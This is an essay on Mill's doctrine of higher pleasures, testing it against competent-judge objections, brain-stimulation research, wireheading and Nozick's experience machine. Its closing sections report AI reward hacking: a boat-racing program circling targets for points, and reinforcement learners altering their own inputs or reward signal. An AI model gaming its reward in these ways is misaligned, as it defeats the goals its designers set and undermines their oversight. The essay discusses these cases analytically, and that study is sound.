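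Hauskeller doubts that people have this preference for higher pleasures at all. He thinks people who really prefer something choose it when they are free to. Someone who enjoys both Mozart and sex will choose one on some evenings and the other on others, depending on how long it has been since the last time and whether he has already paid for concert tickets. If educated people always preferred the higher pleasure, Hauskeller says, most of them would never have sex, because they could always reread a good book instead. In *Books before Chocolate?*, Schaupp (2013) likewise argues that Mill treats the preference as an empirical matter but relies on inconclusive evidence.

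Saunders replies that Mill was not trying to prove it. Critics like Carlyle already believed that poetry was better than push-pin, and Mill only had to show that a utilitarian could agree with them. This is a good defence of Mill's answer to Carlyle, since it is legitimate to grant an opponent's premise and deny that his conclusion follows. But it would not persuade a Benthamite who would take the oyster's life, and it leaves Mill's "unquestionable fact" as an assumption. Saunders deals more successfully with Hauskeller's point about evenings out. He interprets Mill as counting quantity as well as quality, and the pleasure of reading declines after a few hours, so a lover of poetry may sensibly put down the book and eat some cake.

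Hauskeller imagines a fairy godmother who offers him a life of never-ending sexual pleasure if he never reads another book. He would refuse. She then offers him every book ever written, and the time to read them, if he gives up all bodily pleasures. He would almost certainly refuse that too. If refusing to give up a pleasure proved it was the higher one, reading and bodily pleasure would each be higher than the other. He more probably refuses both offers because he wants some of each pleasure.

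Schaupp also thinks that a liking for variety can explain such refusals. Saunders accepts this, and says that a fair test compares some reading with some cake, rather than reading and cake together with cake alone. But a human life contains food and sleep as well as thought, so Mill's comparison between the human being and the pig is not a fair test. Saunders concedes that Mill was perhaps wrong to slide from comparing pleasures to comparing modes of existence. This matters a good deal for Beaumont's reading, because the comparison of modes made a very large gap in value plausible.

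### When experience changes the judge

Suppose a keen card player takes up higher mathematics. At first she would rather play cards, but after five years of training she would rather do mathematics. She now knows both, so her preference for mathematics counts under Mill's test. But the training may have changed what she cares about as well as what she knows, and if so, she may be reporting only her new tastes. *Matters of Life and Death* contains a similar objection, that Mill's test may work where ignorance is the only obstacle but is useless where appreciating a pleasure requires a change of character.

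The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes their preferences. Becoming a parent is a standard example. In *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, Sunstein and Paul (2024) argue that asking whether a policy makes people better off "as judged by themselves" gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. A mother may be glad she had children, but she might have been just as glad of a life without them. Likewise, the mathematician's satisfaction does not show that she would have been worse off playing cards.

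In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised related doubts about theories that identify a person's good with what she would want if she were fully informed. Sobel argued that no single person could know what every possible life is like to live, because living some lives depends on not knowing about others. Someone who remembers living in a city cannot feel the contentment of a villager who has never imagined one. Rosati argued that full information might change a person so much that her new preferences would have no authority over the person she used to be.

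Clark offers Mill a way to distinguish learning from mere change. He thinks a competent judge has a trained sensibility, which resembles both a sense and a skill. An oil painter sees the difference between zinc white and flake white where a layperson sees only white. If the painter's preferences change as a result, it is because she now notices something that was there all along. This is a good description of learning to listen to a string quartet. But hearing more in the quartet does not settle whether it is a better pleasure than a hot bath. A gourmet's palate is a trained sensibility too.

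### The disqualification problem

Plenty of people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower, and Mill gives two explanations. Some people act from "infirmity of character", taking the nearer pleasure although they know it is less valuable, just as people ruin their health through sensual indulgence. Others begin with noble enthusiasms and sink into indolence as they get older. Mill does not believe that this second group voluntarily chose the lower pleasures over the higher. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which dies if a person's work and company do not exercise it, and he believes these people lost it before they devoted themselves to the lower pleasures.

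Mill says first that people who choose lower pleasures know better, and then that they do not. Hauskeller thinks this is a contradiction, but it isn't, because Mill is answering two objections about different people. The first claim is about those who lapse occasionally, and the second is about those who have changed for good.

Hauskeller's charge of circularity is much harder to answer. Take a retired music teacher who played in string quartets for thirty years, and who now spends every evening in a hot bath with a box of chocolates. She seems to know both pleasures, and she prefers the bath. If she is a competent judge, she is evidence against Mill. But a defender of Mill can reason as follows:

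1. Competent judges prefer the higher pleasure.
2. The teacher prefers the lower one.
3. So the teacher is not a competent judge, and must have either a weak will or a dead capacity for music.

The reasoning is valid, but it uses Mill's claim as a premise, so it cannot also support that claim. If the defender has no other way to find out whether the teacher has lost her capacity, he can say the same about everybody who chooses as she does. Suppose that 100 people know both pleasures. Whether 60 of them prefer music or only ten do, he can disqualify the rest, and the remaining judges will be unanimous. The panel's verdict would be the same in either case, so it is no evidence about which pleasure is better. A lover of baths could also disqualify the musicians, by saying that years of practice have killed their capacity to relax.

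Mill can answer this objection, because he defines competence by capacity, not by choice. He also says what destroys the capacity, such as lack of time and unsuitable company, and that people lose it before they give themselves over to lower pleasures. These claims could be true or false, so Hauskeller goes too far when he says that Mill's text gives no way to recognise competent judges except by their choosing the higher pleasure. But Mill never checks his claims. He reports what he believes, and says that "it may be questioned" whether anyone equally susceptible to both kinds ever "knowingly and calmly" preferred the lower.

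To escape the circle, an investigator would have to establish people's capacities before finding out what they choose. She could have the music teacher attend some concerts and take some baths, and ask during each how intensely the teacher is enjoying it. If the teacher enjoys both equally, she has not lost her capacity for music. Any preference for the bath must then come from something other than intensity, and it counts against Mill. Self-reports are unreliable because, as Crisp and Kringelbach (2017) remark in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, people are not particularly good at introspection. But Mill can hardly object to self-reports, since he thinks there is no other way to measure intensity.

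Weakness of will is easier to check. Mill says weak people choose the nearer good, so the investigator could ask the teacher in January how she wants to spend her evenings in June. If she calmly chooses baths for June as well, the nearness of the bath cannot explain her choice.

Clark's account of trained sensibility suggests testing whether the teacher can still hear a wrong note or follow the second violin. That test would not be enough, because people can keep a skill and lose the pleasure. During the breakdown of his early twenties, Mill could take no pleasure in the books and music he had previously enjoyed, though he presumably still knew how to read.

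Neuroscience may eventually offer a check that does not depend on what people say. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, treat liking something and wanting it as separate components of reward. If researchers could measure liking on its own, they might find that the teacher likes quartets as much as ever but no longer wants to hear them. Crisp and Kringelbach report that food, sex, music and the sight of loved ones activate overlapping brain networks, so a single measure might work for both quartets and baths. But they also take this overlap as evidence against Mill's distinction, since it suggests that the pleasure is the same in higher and lower pleasures. They admit that thought might still transform the experience as a whole, though they doubt that it does.

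Mill's comparison of this capacity to a plant suggests a more practical experiment. The investigator could try to revive the teacher's capacity by giving her free time and other players for a year, and then see what she chooses afterwards. Mill's own capacity for pleasure came back gradually with the help of Wordsworth's poems. If most people in the teacher's position returned to music, this would support Mill's view that they had lost a capacity rather than judged against the higher pleasure. But the year might also have given them a new taste, as the card player's training perhaps did. A fair experiment would therefore have to cultivate the lower pleasure just as carefully. If most of the people who then enjoyed both equally still chose the bath, Mill would have to call it the better pleasure under his majority rule.

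## Does the argument count against wireheading and the experience machine?

Mill's argument bears on two imagined futures. In the first, people become wireheads, who get enormous amounts of one kind of pleasure from direct brain stimulation rather than from anything they do. In the second, people live in a perfect simulation, where they seem to write novels and make friends, and can have every kind of pleasure, including the higher pleasures of Socrates.

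Writers on AI also use "wireheading" to mean a system tampering with its own reward signal. That signal is a number, and a system may be able to raise it without feeling anything. Mill was ranking pleasures, so his argument does not apply directly to a system that feels nothing.

### Stimulated bliss

Bentham's arithmetic favours the wirehead. Suppose Haydn again enjoys 1,000 units of pleasure a year, and a wirehead who lives equally long enjoys 5,000. Over 77 years, the wirehead enjoys 385,000 units and Haydn 77,000.

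Mill can reply that bliss without thought, feeling or imagination is a pleasure of mere sensation, so the totals alone don't settle which life is better. If each of Haydn's units is worth ten of the wirehead's, Haydn's life is worth 770,000, well above the wirehead's total. But if a stronger current gives the wirehead more than 10,000 units a year, the wirehead's life is worth more again.

Mill's stricter test seems to offer more protection, because the judges would not give up the higher pleasure for any quantity of the lower one that their nature is capable of. Biology sets that limit for ordinary bodily pleasures, but a device that lets the brain feel more pleasure raises it, and a preference that held against every natural quantity might not hold against the new ones. If higher pleasures are lexically superior, no amount of wirehead bliss could outweigh them, but a lifetime of desserts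 could not make up for losing a little reading either. The bliss could also fall short if each extra year adds less and less value. But then, as with the oyster's ten-millionth bask, we need to explain why the wirehead's fiftieth year is worth less than the first if it feels the same.

None of this counts against moderate stimulation. Mill would have no obvious reason to object to someone who read Plato all day and spent an hour wireheading in the evening, just as he would have none to object to a reader who also eats dessert. He wanted a life rich in enjoyments "both in point of quantity and quality".

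Competent judges are also hard to find. Human beings know something of a pig's pleasures because they eat and sleep too, but nobody has lived for a month in stimulated bliss. Wireheads would know the bliss, but might have lost the capacity to enjoy anything else. A defender of Mill cannot infer that loss from their choice to stay on the wire, because that would repeat the circular reasoning about the retired music teacher. In a fairer trial, the bliss would wear off, and volunteers would spend one month on the wire and the next off it. An investigator could check that they still enjoyed books before asking which month they would rather repeat.

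### Rats, patients and electrodes

The nearest thing to such a trial began with rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would work for only a pulse of current to the brain. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the procedure. Each rat had an electrode in its brain and a lever that switched on the current. The lever worked for three hours and was then disabled for thirty minutes. The experimenters measured the share of half-minute intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. Rats with the electrode in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed frequently and regularly for as long as the current was available. At some other sites the current made no difference, and at others the rats did everything they could to avoid it.

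Olds and Milner thought that this reward might control an animal's behaviour more strongly than any that experimenters had used before. In Olds's later work, some rats pressed the lever up to 5,000 times an hour and went on for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. In Olds's account, included in HedWeb's *James Olds*, a rat that had not eaten for a day set off towards food but stopped where it received the current and never went on.

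A few human patients have behaved similarly. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode deep in her brain, in the right thalamus. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length. She preferred continuous stimulation at 75 per cent of the maximum, with short bursts at full strength, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At her worst, she used it all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged for limits on her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back. Over two years, her compulsive use came with anxiety and almost complete inactivity.

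Much of the later research suggests that the rats and the patient pressed for some reason other than how good the stimulation felt. If so, their choice of stimulation over ordinary life may not be evidence in favor of wireheading.

In *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (2011), Berridge and Kringelbach apply their distinction between liking a reward and wanting it to such electrodes. Researchers estimate how much rats like a taste from their facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste sugar, and they gape at bitter tastes. Stimulating certain tiny brain "hotspots" with opioids or similar chemicals strengthens the response to sugar. The neurotransmitter dopamine mainly drives wanting. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* recounts that researchers first thought dopamine caused pleasure,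 but later came to think that it makes animals seek rewards without necessarily making the rewards more pleasant.

People show the same split. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, which causes dopamine surges in the brain, does not raise ordinary people's ratings of their pleasure. When people take amphetamine, the dopamine surge correlates well with how much more of the drug they want but poorly with how much they like it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews work on the idea that drugs can make the wanting system lastingly oversensitive in some people. An addict can therefore crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

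Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that the "pleasure electrodes" probably gave neither rats nor people much real pleasure. They are inferring what other creatures felt, and the conclusion may not hold for every patient, since Portenoy's reported erotic pleasure. But it explains why compulsive choice is weak evidence for Mill's purposes. His test depends on which of two pleasures people prefer *as pleasures*, and a rat pressing 5,000 times an hour would look the same whether it felt intense pleasure or just could not stop.

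Portenoy's patient is a more interesting witness because she had lived for decades without the stimulator and so could compare life with and without it. Her testimony is inconsistent, since she pressed all day but also begged for limits. Mill would probably attribute the pressing to weakness of character and give more weight to her pleas. But she took the pleas back, and she was only one woman, in chronic pain, whose device had serious side effects.

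These studies also give opponents of wireheading only limited support. If the electrodes produced wanting without much liking, they did not test bliss. A better device might produce the liking itself, though this would be difficult because the hotspots seem to work only together, and suppressing one cancels the effect of stimulating another. Berridge and Kringelbach describe pleasure as a "gloss" that the brain adds to a sensation. If they are right, a device might one day add that gloss to whatever a person was doing, including reading Plato, and Mill's argument gives no reason to refuse such a device.

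### The experience machine

Nozick described his experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and has the experience of writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. She chooses two years of experiences in advance from a large library, then comes out briefly to choose the next two years. While inside, she thinks it is all really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse to enter, because he thought they want to do certain things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that human beings did not make.

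The quality of pleasures alone does not rule out the experience machine, because its library of experiences can include the life of Socrates. The customer can puzzle over justice, embarrass a complacent general in argument, and feel dissatisfied with her own ignorance. If the quality of a pleasure depends on what it is like to have it, her pleasures are as high as Socrates' own. Mill's judges would tell her to choose the Socrates programme over the pig programme, but not to stay out of the machine.

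Crisp tests this with two imaginary people in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*. Ahmed spends most of his time on study and good works, which he thoroughly enjoys, and some on pleasures like food and drink. Bina has been comatose since a traffic accident, but she dreams a life that feels almost exactly like his, in which she visits the National Gallery, swims and helps a friend. Crisp distinguishes two forms of the view that a good life consists of enjoyable experiences. On the wide form, only how things seem from the inside matters, so Bina's life is as good for her as Ahmed's is for him. On the veridical form, only experiences of real things count, so her life is worthless.

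Mill's text allows either form. He seems to have thought of pleasure as a sensation, which favours the wide form, though Crisp does not think this settles the question. The veridical form looks more attractive because many people will refuse to believe that Bina's life is as good as Ahmed's. But Mill held that only enjoyment makes an experience good, and Bina enjoys hers just as much.

Crisp suggests Mill could reply that Bina may not be a competent judge of how enjoyable her experiences are, because she does not know they are unreal. Someone who has woken from a dream of riding a horse can compare the dream with a real ride and value the two differently. Mill could then say that being genuine is part of a pleasure's quality and makes the pleasure more pleasurable.

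Oddly, this would make Bina wrong about how much she is enjoying her swim, although she is not missing anything about how it feels. A judge who marks down the dream ride *because* there was no horse appears to be judging something other than enjoyment. Crisp asks why genuineness, like nobility, could not simply be valuable in its own right.

Crisp eventually gives up hedonism for this sort of reason, but he rejects the more extreme view that only the combination of enjoyment and reality has any value. He thinks Bina is still better off than she would be if she experienced nothing. He also thinks a morose naturalist who catalogues the wildlife of an unexplored part of Africa may have a better life for it, even if he never enjoys the work. After the naturalist's death, his catalogue might lead someone else to discover a link between species of birds. Crisp counts that achievement as good for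 the naturalist, though he never experiences it. Mill could not accept this and remain a hedonist.

The perfectionist reading of Mill gives a firmer answer about wireheads. They exercise none of the capacities central to human nature, so their lives go badly however good they feel. Its answer about the experience machine depends on how the machine works. Nozick's customer has picked two years of experiences in advance, so she isn't really making the choices she seems to make, and Mill valued people's choosing their own plan of life. But if a simulation responded to her decisions and she proved a theorem inside it, the reasoning would be hers and the proof would be as good as one written at a desk. Her courage might be real too, if she believed the danger was. Her friendships would still be one-sided unless other people were connected to the same simulation. A perfectionist therefore has much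 less reason to object to a shared, interactive simulation than to Nozick's machine.

### Would people plug in?

Nozick's case rests partly on the prediction that people will refuse to plug into the machine. If they do, that is evidence against psychological hedonism, the theory that people are motivated only by their own pleasure. Stephen Law criticises that theory in the John Templeton Foundation's *The Experience Machine Beckons. How Should We Respond?* (2026), pointing out that good feelings after an act of generosity need not have been the motive for it. Mill's hedonism is about what is good for people, and they could be wrong to refuse what is good for them. Their refusal is still some evidence against his view, especially because he relied on informed preferences. The surveys suggest that this evidence is less clear than Nozick assumed.

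The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. He reversed the question and asked students to imagine that, because of a mistake, they had been living in a machine all along. They could stay in it or return to their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. The figure was 50 per cent when the real life was that of a rich artist in Monaco, and 87 per cent when it was life in a maximum-security prison.

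If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, nearly all of them should have left. The prison result is the least damaging to Nozick, since someone can value reality and still not want to go to prison for it. The Monaco result is stronger evidence against him, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. Many of them seem to have been attached to the life they knew. That attachment may be more than bias, since a student may not want to lose her parents and friends even after learning that they are simulated.

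Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias altogether. In a version close to Nozick's original, 84 per cent of his respondents declined the machine. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his best experiences in the machine. Weijers asked which would be better for the stranger from now on, leaving aside the effects on his family and everyone else. Respondents were almost evenly divided. Weijers's question suits Mill's purposes better than Nozick's question does, because it sets duty aside, as Mill's test does, and gives neither life the advantage of familiarity.

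In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), only 29 per cent of respondents said they would enter the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similarly good experiences, and 89 per cent would take one that improved their abilities. People seem to object less when the device leaves more of their ordinary life in place. Professional philosophers are more hostile to the machine. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 77 per cent said they would not enter it and 13 per cent said they would, but the survey did not correct for status quo bias. These studies suggest that many people care about reality for its own sake, but that the near-unanimous refusal Nozick relied on was partly due to how he asked the question.

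### Pleasure and reward in writing on AI

*Deep Utopia* (2024), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, asks what would be left for people to do if technology had solved all practical problems and could give them any state of mind. Bostrom starts with pleasure and adds other goods, including the "texture" of experience, activity done for its own sake, and purposes that people set themselves. Texture resembles Mill's quality of pleasure, since a wirehead's bliss could be intense but have little texture. An experience machine could supply texture too, so the case against it depends more on the later additions.

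Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reaches a similar view without mentioning Mill. In his 2007 essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, on the website Read the Sequences, he recalls a futurist who predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were possible but said he would make sure never to take them. He thinks full value requires both a real discovery and somebody who enjoys it. He would not, for example, value beautiful pictures on a screensaver that nobody ever saw.

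The pill falls between the wire and the machine because it stimulates the brain directly but produces a feeling that Mill would have ranked among the highest. Mill's hedonism therefore gives him little reason to refuse it, unless he counts the discovery itself as part of the pleasure. Yudkowsky can refuse it easily because he isn't a hedonist. Since he requires both components only for *full* value, he can also agree with Crisp that Bina gets something out of her dreams.

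The chapter on well-being in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, lists Mill among the hedonists and reports the criticism that hedonism treats physical and intellectual pleasures as equally significant. That is a fair criticism of Bentham, but Mill wrote his doctrine of higher pleasures to deny it, and the passage does not mention his reply. This matters in practice because a developer who took hedonism to mean Bentham's version might design an assistant to maximise pleasant feelings of any kind.

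*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites both Mill and Nozick in a list of basic harms that chatbots might do to people who form relationships with them. It cites Mill for reduced happiness and Nozick for reduced connection with the physical world. Because the two harms are separate, a companion could make its user happier and still do harm by drawing the user away from real places and practices. This is Nozick's objection to the experience machine on a small scale. The list doesn't include Mill's higher pleasures, though they would support a different worry, that easy conversation might crowd out pleasures that take more effort.

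Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, makes the closest comparison between utilitarianism and reward tampering. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward. Roff argues that such a system is like a hedonistic utilitarian, with reward in place of pleasure. Both will exploit any source of what they maximise. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a program in a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting targets along the course. It scored more by circling through the same targets than by finishing the race. Roff also discusses Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's finding that reinforcement learners would use any chance to alter their own inputs just before receiving them, and likens this to entering Nozick's experience machine.

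Roff cites Mill on rights, and elsewhere writes, without naming him, that people want to posit "higher" or "lower" pleasures when they object to a life of push-pin. The comparison works well as an account of maximising, but it fails in two places. A utilitarian who could help other people would have a reason to stay out of the machine, because utilitarians count everyone's happiness. The boat's designers wanted the program to finish the race, and did not object to circling as a low pleasure.

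A designer could try to copy Mill by giving more reward for better achievements, such as ten times as many points for finishing as for hitting a target. That might well have stopped the boat from circling. But a system that can alter its own reward signal could still give itself the higher reward without finishing anything. Mill's ranking also depends on judges who have felt both pleasures, whereas the designer chooses the weights.

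The comparison would become closer if AI systems could feel pleasure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, AI systems built around a language model. If pleasure is a distinctive felt quality, hedonism implies that these agents have no well-being. *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out that other theories, on which a life can go well without felt experience, seem to allow for their well-being. It also cites an argument by Moret (2025) that there is a non-negligible chance that advanced systems have well-being on all the main theories, including hedonism. A system that felt pleasure when it tampered with its reward would be a wirehead in the original sense. Mill's question about the quality of its pleasure would then apply, but a competent judge would be even harder to find than in the pig's case.
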